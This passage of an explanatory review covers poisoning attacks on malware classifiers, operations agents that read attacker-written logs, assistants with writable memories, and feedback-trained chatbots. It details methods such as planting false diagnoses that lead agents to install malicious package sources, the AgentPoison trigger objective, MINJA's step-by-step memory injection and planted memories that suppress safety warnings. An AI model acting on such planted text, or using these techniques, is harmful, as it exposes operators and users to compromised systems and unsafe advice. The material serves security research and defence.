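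The attacker uploads many slightly different versions of a target file with the wrong label. As in the TikTok attack, the goal is to make the classifier misjudge the original, which the attacker doesn't have to alter. The poisoned copies of the malware don't need to run, so the attack avoids the problem that limited Severi and colleagues.

Yang, Wang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless targets and labelled files by combining the results of all 13 engines. With 100 poisoned files per target, eight classifiers misjudged an average of 92% of the targets. The poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data per target, or 3.7% for all 60 targets. With five files per target (0.22% of the data in total), the attack's success rate was 56%. The strongest of six defences reduced the 92% rate only to 82%.

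The attack's effects were less balanced on VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines. Harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for many datasets to label them malware. Altered malware went from 52 detections to 29, so almost any dataset would still label it correctly. The researchers argue that rewriting more bytes could fool the remaining engines, but they did not show it. For now, there is much better evidence that outsiders can create false malware labels on a real platform than that they can create false harmless ones.

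In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of malware samples so that a classifier would miss them. They then added some of the altered samples to a new classifier's training data with the label "harmless". When these made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that got past the new classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, stayed at about 0.996, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

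The jump is partly due to the dataset. It contained only 17 malware families and many similar files, and Košťál and Jureček think the classifier had overfitted, or learned the quirks of those files. When they tested the unpoisoned classifier on their other, more varied dataset, it detected only 28% of the malware. A classifier trained on the varied data already missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so an attack had much less room to increase that rate.

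The 92.8% figure is also for the case in which every altered sample gets the wrong label. When at most a tenth were mislabelled, the poisoned data generally made the classifier better at catching altered malware, because it learned what such files look like from the correctly labelled samples. On the first dataset, the poisoning began to do harm once a fifth of the labels were wrong. Most leading antivirus engines resisted the altered files fairly well, so a vendor that combines their verdicts might mislabel few enough samples for the altered files to improve its classifier.

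### Would a real pipeline dilute the poison?

All these researchers poisoned classifiers they had trained themselves. Their laboratory rates may overstate the danger to a vendor whose pipeline removes duplicates, trains on a sample of the submitted files and combines several models. How much they overstate it depends on the attack.

Removing exact duplicates does nothing, because every poisoned file is slightly different. Removing near-duplicates should work well against the TikTok attack and Bi-Iocane, which use many slightly altered copies of one file. A defender could also look for nearly identical files with opposite labels and send them to an analyst. This would do little against Severi and colleagues' backdoor, since the attacker can put the trigger in thousands of unrelated programs.

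Some research datasets contain duplicated samples and contradictory labels. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of datasets that represent malware as images, found a class whose 142 images were all near-duplicates. In another dataset, 19 programs appeared as both malware and harmless software. These are academic collections, so they are weak evidence of how carefully a vendor works.

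Random sampling leaves the poisoning rate unchanged on average but reduces the number of poisoned files. If a vendor trains on a tenth of the files it receives, an attacker who uploads five TikTok copies has a 41% chance of getting at least one into training. The attacker can easily offset this by uploading 50 copies, which restores the expected number in training to five.

The size of commercial datasets is a bigger problem for the attacker. In a training set of 100 million files, a 1% poisoning rate means a million uploads, while the attacker in 2013 sent Microsoft about 2,300. The difficulty depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of files. Severi and colleagues argue that a backdoor works by outweighing the other files near the trigger, which suggests that a rare combination might need far less than 1%. For TikTok, those other files would be the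 genuine versions that the vendor has labelled harmless, and a large vendor probably has many. None of these experiments varied dataset size enough to settle the question.

Combining models helps less if they all learn from the same files and labels. The same Bi-Iocane files worked against eight classifiers that used six kinds of features. Severi and colleagues' triggers also carried over between LightGBM and the neural network, although both used EMBER features. With only the 17 editable features, a trigger designed on one model cut the other's detection to about 55%. Methods that do not depend on the poisoned data, such as running a suspicious file in a sandbox, should help more. For well-known apps, a vendor can also keep a list of developers' digital signatures so that it never flags a genuine copy. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this would protect some of their possible targets,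 since altering an app breaks its signature.

### Classifiers paired with drift detectors

Some pipelines add a drift detector, a second model that ranks files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts examine the highest-ranked files, and the vendor retrains on them. To go undetected, malware must look harmless to the classifier and also resemble the training data closely enough that analysts don't examine it.

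*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested clean-label backdoors against such a pair. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files and used them to build substitute models. The attacker could only increase feature values, such as by making a file larger. Analysts inspected the 500 strangest files out of about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps. The researchers assumed that all the new training files came from the attacker, which favors the attack.

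Against the Windows classifier alone, attacks with 100 poisoned files, or about 0.3% of the training data, succeeded 87% to 100% of the time. Poisoning contributed little to this, because an attacker who made the same changes to malware without poisoning anything evaded the classifier 96% to 100% of the time. Poisoning made more difference when the attacker could change less. On Android, with 50 editable features, 4,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from about 72% to 87%.

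Once a drift detector was added, increasing the number of poisoned files beyond a certain point could lower the attacker's overall success. One detector, CADE, uses an autoencoder, like the industrial detectors described earlier, and treats a file as ordinary if its compressed code lies near the centre of a known class. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder has to give them different codes, which fill the space near the centre of the harmless class. It then places files with the trigger farther out, where CADE is more likely to treat them as unusual. In one Windows test, the average distance of these files from the centre doubled as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000.

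This protection is partly accidental, because it can depend on the autoencoder's size. With a larger autoencoder, which has more room for different codes, Windows files with the trigger moved slightly closer to the centre of the harmless programs as the poison increased. On Android, files with the trigger moved away from the harmless centre with either size in most tests. An attacker could also send fewer files, since 100 were enough to fool the Windows classifier.

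## Operations agents that act on logs and metrics

An operations agent is a language model that looks after computer systems by reading their telemetry, working out what has broken, and proposing or carrying out a repair. Outsiders write some of that telemetry, so they can plant a false explanation that leads the agent to a harmful repair. The attacks in the previous sections all change the defender's system, usually by changing what it learns, whereas this attack changes only what the model reads.

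### From an alert to a repair

These agents read three kinds of telemetry. Logs are text records of single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Traces follow one request as it passes from service to service.

An agent usually starts work when it receives an alert, such as one for too many website errors within a minute. It then queries the telemetry in rounds, using what it finds in each round to decide where to look next. It submits its diagnosis and proposed repair either to an engineer or to another agent that can run commands. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on such agents in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. In an example run from their 2025 preprint, an agent investigating "page not found" errors listed the running services, read logs and traces, checked the firewall rules and attributed the errors to a wrong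 port setting.

Most of these systems leave the repair to people. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 of them and found that 14 only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes themselves. The agents also make many mistakes without an attacker. In *SREGym* (2026), a test on live systems with deliberately introduced faults, agents found the cause in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Every combination of agent and model did worse when the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

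### How strangers write in the logs

When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server typically logs the address they requested. It may also log the page they say they came from and the User-Agent header, which is meant to identify the browser. The person making the request can choose all of this text. On a social network, trying to follow a user who doesn't exist can put the made-up username in the log. An outsider can therefore get a whole sentence into the log by using it as a page address or a username.

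As under the contamination assumption, the attacker can only add entries, which requires no fault in the logging. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers should record such details faithfully, and that doing so passes attackers' text to every program that reads the log. When Microsoft searched for false telemetry in 2013, it was looking for machines that sent false reports. Here the report is accurate but includes text the attacker wrote.

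In *The Trifecta* (2025), the security company Tenable demonstrated ordinary prompt injection against a real product, Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that summarises logs. Tenable's researchers put an instruction in the User-Agent header of a request to a mock victim's service. When the victim asked the assistant about the log entry, the assistant followed the instruction. The victim could see the planted text only by opening an extra panel of details. Google has since fixed the flaw.

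### A false explanation with a repair attached

Pasquini and colleagues used a less obvious kind of text, the telemetry that an agent reads. Their attacker has only an ordinary visitor's access and doesn't know which agent or model the company uses or which details it logs. The attack needs a public website or similar interface, an agent that reads the telemetry, and at least one telemetry field that repeats something a visitor sent. They assumed the defender had not prepared for this attack, though they also tested some existing defences.

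The planted text contains an explanation of the fault and a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. In the main example, the stated cause of "page not found" errors was a web server too old for the site's encryption settings, and the repair was to add a new source of software packages and upgrade the server from it. If the attacker controls that source, the upgrade installs the attacker's code. In another version, the repair was to go back to an old database release with a known security hole.

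The attacker puts the text in many faulty requests, which add it to the telemetry and cause the errors that trigger the alert. The agent then investigates a real burst of errors and finds an explanation that fits them.

In one run on a test social network, the agent checked several metrics, then read the web server's logs, where it found the text inside error messages about nonexistent users. It accepted the explanation and the repair. It also looked up the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen a correct technical detail that outsiders don't normally know.

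The researchers tested two agent designs, two models, three applications and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs.

| What varied | Option | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| Application | Online shop | 92% |
| Application | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| Agent design | Flash | 89% |
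| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| Model | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Go back to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| Harmful repair | Add a malicious package source | 88% |
| Harmful repair | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

An attack counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. Another language model judged the match, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore how often agents chose the harmful repair. Companies would probably carry it out less often where an engineer has to approve it, but the experiments did not measure how often engineers would notice the problem.

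On the online shop, the attack succeeded 92% of the time even though only about 5.5% of the attacker's requests left the planted text anywhere in the telemetry. The hotel application was harder to attack because the text reached only the traces, where it was recorded as part of a web address and garbled by URL encoding.

The newer model, GPT-4.1, resisted more often, but it still chose the harmful repair in 82% of runs with the Flash agent, the more resistant of the two designs. The planted entries look odd, since there is no reason for an error message to contain repair advice, and more capable models are more likely to notice. Both models are now old, so current ones may do considerably better, though an attacker can try again after a failure. The attack also worked without an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs when the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 inspected the systems on a schedule.

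### Why a diagnosis is harder to spot than an order

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. They attached these to the same kind of harmful repair and tested them on the application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None worked, even with the model's external safeguards switched off. In just over half the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious, and in most of the others it ignored the text.

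An ordinary prompt injection tries to replace the agent's task, which gives the model two conflicting sets of instructions. A false diagnosis leaves the task unchanged. The agent is already looking for the cause of the errors and a way to stop them, and the planted text seems to offer both, so the model treats it as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that score well without doing what their designers wanted. The name fits loosely, because nothing in these experiments rewards the agent for its answer.

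The distinction isn't entirely clear, because the second half of the planted text is worded as advice and could pass for an instruction. The ten standard injections were also generic. One claimed to come from a novelist and another from a student with a deadline, and neither claim had much to do with servers. The comparison shows that a relevant explanation helps the attacker a great deal, but not that every explicit instruction would fail. Tenable's instruction worked, although on a different product.

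Detectors built to catch prompt injection missed most of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged any clean text. They checked the telemetry one line at a time, and a single line isn't enough to tell whether a server is too old for its encryption settings, which the agent could only find out by checking the server.

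*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing logs, metrics and traces and asking for more evidence when they disagree. It acknowledges that several signals can agree and still be wrong. That is a problem here because the attacker's requests cause real errors that also show up in the metrics. The comparison would help only if it included an independent test of the claimed cause.

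They also recommend that every change pass a check that the model can't bypass. A rule that allows only approved package sources would stop the attack in the main example, however convincing the diagnosis was. Downgrades are harder to forbid because reverting to an earlier release is a normal fix for a bad update, but the rule could still refuse versions with known security holes.

### Replacing what outsiders wrote

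Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. During setup, the defender sends the application many faulty requests containing a harmless marker, then searches all the telemetry for it. An attacker could also put text in any field where the marker appears. A language model then writes templates that identify those fields in loosely structured logs, while a simpler program handles data with a strict format. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

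When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each untrusted field with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that a hundred failures came from one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

None of the attacks in the main experiment worked when AIOpsShield was running. To test whether the defence made the agent less effective when there was no attacker, the researchers ran 12 tasks three times each, with and without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

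This is good evidence that AIOpsShield does little harm to the agent's performance on these tasks, but the tasks are a narrow test. The agent failed five of the 12 every time even without the defence, so the defence could not make it do worse on those. All 12 involved either a wrong network port or a missing database account, and diagnosing these faults should not require reading what users typed. AIOpsShield would probably do more harm when user input itself causes the fault, for example if a service crashes on names with unusual characters.

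The protection also depends on the setup finding every field that outsiders can write to. The defender has an advantage because they can read the application's code, but a missed field or a log entry without a regular structure could let outsiders' text through. The researchers recommend checking the automatically written patterns by hand. Zhao and colleagues note that log formats can differ between releases, so the defender would presumably need to repeat the setup after updates.

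AIOpsShield does not stop an attacker who can write to the agent's other sources or give it a malicious tool. It also does not change numeric metrics, so someone who floods a site with bad requests can still raise the error count and make the agent look for a fault, though the agent will not find a false explanation planted by the attacker.

### When a wrong diagnosis goes on file

Agents consult an operations team's runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems, and its reports on past incidents. One system in Zhao and colleagues' survey drew its examples from more than 100,000 past incidents.

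Suppose an engineer accepts the false diagnosis about the web server and files a report. Months later, a similar burst of errors occurs for some other reason, and the agent finds the old report and recommends the same malicious package source. The attacker has done nothing new, and the original log entry may no longer exist. AIOpsShield would not help, because it cleans telemetry and the false claim is now in a report. The report may also be more convincing than the strange sentence in the original error message, because it is tidily written, gives the correct version number and has a colleague's name on it.

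Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can retrieve an incorrect diagnosis and use it to support a later one. They recommend that stored records include an expiry date and a verified outcome, but none of the memory systems they reviewed is reported to handle both reliably. Several systems save procedures or notes from an investigation before it is clear whether the repair worked. Their audit also found no system that had been tested on learning from incidents, so there is little evidence of how often a wrong diagnosis is reused.

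Verifying outcomes should catch many honest mistakes, but it may not catch this attack, because the attacker causes the errors and can stop causing them once the harmful repair is in place. The repair would then appear to have worked, and the report would be filed as a success.

An attacker may also be able to change a runbook directly. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) notes that runbooks often come from wikis or shared repositories that many people can edit, and that some systems import tickets automatically. Someone with access to the wiki may be able to rewrite the correct procedure, which an outsider who can only add log entries cannot do.

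Patel and colleagues gave a small open-weight model a runbook that told it to ignore its instructions and delete a whole group of running services. Their filter rejected the runbook every time, and with the filter off, the model never recommended the deletion in 20 analyses. But the runbook's wording was as blatant as the standard injections that failed against Pasquini and colleagues' agents. Patel and colleagues say a subtler version, such as a note that recreating the services is standard practice, would get past their filter, but they didn't test whether the model would follow it. The success of false diagnoses in logs suggests that subtler wording would work better in runbooks too.

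A stored rule can be harmful even when every record behind it is true. In an example from *MemForm* (2026), an attacker selects past incidents in which restarting a service was safe, and the agent generalizes them into a rule to restart any service that fails a health check.

Bilal and colleagues class runbooks and incident reports as "semi-trusted" because they are valuable but may be outdated or poisoned. They recommend using reviewed or signed documents and filtering them by owner and age. Agents can treat a past fix as a lead, but should confirm it with independent evidence before proposing a change. Bilal and colleagues also say that few security tests exist specifically for operations.

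Their most restrictive advice is that agents should not keep memories between incidents by default. They give privacy as the reason, but the rule would also stop an agent from carrying a false diagnosis forward in its own notes, a risk shared by assistants that remember things about their users. It would not remove the false diagnosis from reports that people file. Agents would also have to diagnose recurring faults again, which takes more work than recognising a known failure.

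## Assistants and agents with memories that outsiders can write

An operations agent may work well without memories of earlier tasks, but a personal assistant is much less useful if it forgets that its owner is vegetarian. Many assistants therefore save preferences, notes and records of past tasks as text. When a new request arrives, the software finds the closest entries and gives them to the model with the request. These entries change how the agent behaves, so saving them is a form of learning without retraining. An outsider who gets a false entry into the store poisons the agent much as a spammer poisons a spam filter.

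### Writing, retrieval and use

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to save something, or follow a standing rule from its developer to save whatever seems important. It may condense a long conversation into notes when its context window fills up. Some agents also write up a finished task as a procedure to reuse. In all but the first case, the model selects what to keep while reading a mixture of the user's words, web pages and emails.

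The wording of a memory entry can hide its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes an extraction prompt in the style of Mem0, a widely used memory system. The prompt instructs a model to turn a conversation into at most 16 entries, each with a text and a type, such as "fact", "preference" or "rule". The model should phrase users' statements as being about the user, and the assistant's as recommendations or information. But an entry has no separate field for its source, so the source is recorded only if the model includes it in the text.

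For retrieval, many agents use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If E(q) is the list for the request and E(k) the list for a stored entry, their similarity is

E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

The agent fetches only the few entries that score as closest to the request, often between 3 and 20, so the share of poisoned entries in the whole store matters less than it does for a spam filter. Five false entries among 100,000 can be everything the agent fetches if they are the closest ones.

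Some agents retrieve memories differently. HERMES, an open-source agent, copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw, also open-source, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

The retrieved text then becomes part of the model's context. The model tends to imitate records of past tasks and follow stored preferences, and it can't reliably distinguish entries that came from the user from those that came from a stranger's web page.

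### AgentPoison: inserting records directly

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in this kind of store. Their attacker has a copy of an embedding model and can insert records directly, perhaps because another company hosts the store or because it draws on Wikipedia. The attack also requires somebody to include the trigger, a short phrase, in a later request.

Each planted record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The agent should retrieve these records whenever the trigger appears and otherwise leave them alone. To achieve this, the attacker looks for a trigger x that minimises

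L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

L_uni(x) = − average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖ over requests q and clusters n

L_cpt(x) = average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖ over requests q

Here q ⊕ x is a request with the trigger inserted, cₙ is the centre of a cluster of ordinary requests, Ē(x) is the average position of the requests with the trigger, and λ balances the two terms. The first term moves requests with the trigger away from ordinary ones, and the second moves them closer together. A new request with the trigger is then closest to the planted records, so the system retrieves those instead of legitimate ones. Two further constraints make the harmful action likely and keep the sentence readable.

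Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among the 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 among a medical-records agent's 700. On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned entries in 81% of tests. When they did, they chose the attacker's action 59% of the time. The attack had its intended final effect in 63% of all tests, and accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

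The 63% may include some mistakes the attack didn't cause. When the medical agent ran on Llama 3, it chose the attacker's action in at most 22% of tests, yet the attack counted as a success in 66% to 69%. Without an attack, that agent answered only 33% to 38% of questions correctly. The paper also gives the poisoning rate as below 0.1%, but 2 records in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

### MINJA: sending ordinary requests

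Few outsiders can insert records directly into the memory of a company's agent. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called MINJA that doesn't require direct access. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the answers. In response to the requests, the agent itself writes harmful records into a memory that all its users share.

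Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should refer to B. The agent repeats the claim as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B, and the system stores the question with the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, cutting a little more of the added text each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples, so it keeps repeating the false step even as the attacker removes the claim. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent finds this record and copies its reasoning.

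Dong and colleagues tried this on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each setup had nine pairs of a victim term and a replacement, such as two patients or two products. In the medical and shopping tests, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions that mentioned the victim term. Across all setups, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of the test questions. The rate on test questions ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for swapped products with GPT-4o.

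MINJA requires less of the attacker than AgentPoison does, since the attacker needs only an account. But it works only if users share one memory, which Dong and colleagues say is common because agents do better with more past cases to draw on. Some agents store only the tasks that a user marks as satisfactory. This gives little protection, since attackers can approve their own records, like the spammers who voted on their own mail.

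However, none of the experiment's ordinary questions mentioned the victim term. This favoured the attacker, because the agent had no legitimate records about that patient or product to retrieve instead.

### Memories that already hold legitimate records

When Dong and colleagues also raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapped patients, from 96% to 89% for swapped medicines, and hardly at all for products. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, which makes the poisoned records harder to retrieve.

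Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and found that a few legitimate records about the victim made a much bigger difference. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, success fell to about 6% and 0%. It rose again to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three.

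This is a small study, with one pair of patients and usually two attack questions per attempt. The agent also matched records by spelling instead of meaning. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital's millions of records would make the attack very difficult. That seems too optimistic, because most of those records would concern other patients and would rarely compete with the attacker's. A new patient might have no records.

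*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with five memory systems and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker adds one instruction to something the agent reads during its first task, such as an email, and does nothing more. The instruction might tell the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account. The agent then does 4 to 59 other tasks. Some runs started with an empty memory, and others with about 48 earlier conversations stored.

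| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison, memory empty at start | Same, with earlier conversations | Runs in which the attack worked at least once, memory empty at start | Same, with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 60% | 45% |

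The agents stored the poison about as often in both conditions, so the earlier conversations mostly helped by competing with it when the agents retrieved memories. Even in the worst case with a filled memory, the attack affected only about 5% of later tasks. But a run averaged 22 tasks, and one unauthorised transfer may be all the attacker wants. Forty-eight conversations is a short history for an assistant that someone uses every day, so longer use could reduce these rates further.

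Mem0 stored the poison in only about half the runs, probably because it keeps only the short facts it extracts. Attackers can adapt to this filtering. *MemPoison* (2026), which targets agents that store only selected information, reports success rates of up to 95%.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to write to assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or the best place for some service. Microsoft's researchers checked AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Anyone can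 add the buttons with a free software package called CiteMET.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any assistant then recommended a company more often. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of an executive signing a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. The trade publication Search Engine Land also tells website owners that the buttons don't guarantee citations.

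Planted promotion can hurt the brand it promotes. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers put a promotional instruction in one of four documents about a brand, and the model stopped listing the brand among its top two recommendations, although the other three were clean. That experiment used retrieved documents, not saved memories. If memories work the same way, someone could keep a competitor from being recommended by planting a clumsy advertisement for it.

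Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how often a planted memory changes an assistant's later answers, though the memory concerned a preference instead of a product. A user asks an assistant to summarise a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. The assistant writes notes about the user and later answers an unrelated question with those notes in view. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved a note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Their later answers omitted critical information 93% and 84% of the time, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning," without warning about carbon monoxide.

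The planted line also made these models more likely to decide for users. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% of answers and DeepSeek in 95%, compared with 0% for both when the memory was neutral.

Results differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line, and GPT-6 Luna saved a note about brevity in 13% of cases but never the part about warnings. Neither model's answers got worse. The planted note was always in view, so the models didn't have to retrieve it from among other memories. The study shows that a planted memory can strongly change later advice, but it doesn't show that the companies Microsoft identified gained any customers.

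### Separate memories and labelled sources

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA in its basic form, because the attacker's records never reach anyone else. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but that is a much harder attack. Separate memories also prevent users from benefiting from each other's work. In a hospital, one doctor's successful query can help the next doctor, which is why Sunil and colleagues consider sharing necessary. A hospital could instead share only the records that staff have checked, but checking them would take staff time.

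Keeping users' memories separate doesn't stop attacks through planted web pages or emails, since the user's own agent reads them. Dash and colleagues tested this kind of attack on OpenClaw and HERMES with no memory shared between users. OpenClaw wrote the attacker's content to memory in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once written, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory automatically, which makes it easier to poison but presumably also better at remembering useful things.

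Filtering out suspicious text misses too many attacks. Dash and colleagues' best detector caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information, such as a network guide that describes re-entering your password on a certain site as standard procedure.

If the software records where each memory entry came from, known as its provenance, it doesn't have to judge the text. It could label a claim from a web page as coming from that page, and never treat it as the user's preference. This should stop the attack in Cahyono's study. Dash and colleagues recommend recording provenance but did not test it. The main drawback is that agents would give less weight to outside information that is true and useful, such as a colleague's email with a new meeting place.

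Prompts planted through the links that Microsoft found would be harder to label, because they appear in the chat box as if the user had typed them. The software would have to mark prompts that came from a link. Provenance wouldn't prevent MINJA, since the attacker really is a user, but it would identify the account behind the records, which would help the defender remove the attacker's other records.

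Asking a model how far to trust each entry is an unreliable defence. Sunil and colleagues built a system that gave every candidate entry a trust score based on several checks, some of which the model performed. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. It accepted 82 entries with perfect scores when it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 54 of them were poisoned.

### Confirmation, expiry and deletion

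Asking users to approve each entry would show them memories that an agent would otherwise save without their knowledge. None of these experiments tested this defense, but one of Dash and colleagues' attacks suggests how it could fail. The planted text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes", which people often type for other reasons. This got the attacker's content into memory in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. A useful confirmation would therefore have to appear outside the conversation and show the exact entry and its source. Even this wouldn't stop MINJA, because the attacker would be the user approving the entry.

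Frequent requests for approval would also annoy people, who might start approving everything. An assistant could ask only about lasting preferences and rules, which affect many later answers, and save routine facts without asking. But that would leave false facts like the one in the network guide unchecked.

Expiry limits how long an overlooked entry can do harm. It does little against MINJA, because the attacker can poison the memory shortly before the victim uses it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the planted instruction lost influence over time in four of the five systems, even without a special expiry rule. Letta was the exception, probably because it always keeps a core part of its memory in its context. Expiry also removes good entries. A user would not want an assistant to forget a nut allergy after 90 days, so the time limit should depend on what the entry is for.

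Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. But deleting only the original poisoned entry would leave any copies in place, and agents can copy poison into new entries when they write up later tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests with refined attack wording and similar tasks, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included such a copy, depending on the memory system.

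*MemAudit* (2026) proposes a way to trace harmful behaviour back to the stored entries that caused it, which should help defenders find copies of them. A defender could also restore a backup made before the first bad entry. This removes every copy, but it requires knowing when that entry was stored, and the user loses everything the agent has legitimately learned since.

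## Chatbots trained on user feedback

A poisoned memory affects only the people whose assistants read it. Votes on a chatbot's answers can affect many more people, because some companies train on them, and training changes the weights of a model that all the chatbot's users share. False votes resemble the false "not spam" reports that spammers sent to webmail providers. A chatbot is harder to protect, though, because a message is either spam or not, while a company often has no correct answer to check against a vote on a joke or a piece of advice.

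### From a vote to a changed model

Preference tuning is the further training of a language model toward answers that people rated higher. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe a common version:

1. The developer trains the model to imitate good example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
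3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers a is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the last step, the developer also penalises the chatbot for departing too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it might produce strange text that scores well.

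Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single votes, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as they are. For a vote f, which is +1 or −1, KTO minimises

1 − σ(βf(r − z)), with r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability before tuning, z measures overall drift, β sets how strongly the model reacts, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An upvote therefore makes the answer more likely, and a downvote makes it less likely.

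An ordinary user controls the prompt and the vote. The chatbot writes the answer, and the company decides which votes to use and how much they count.

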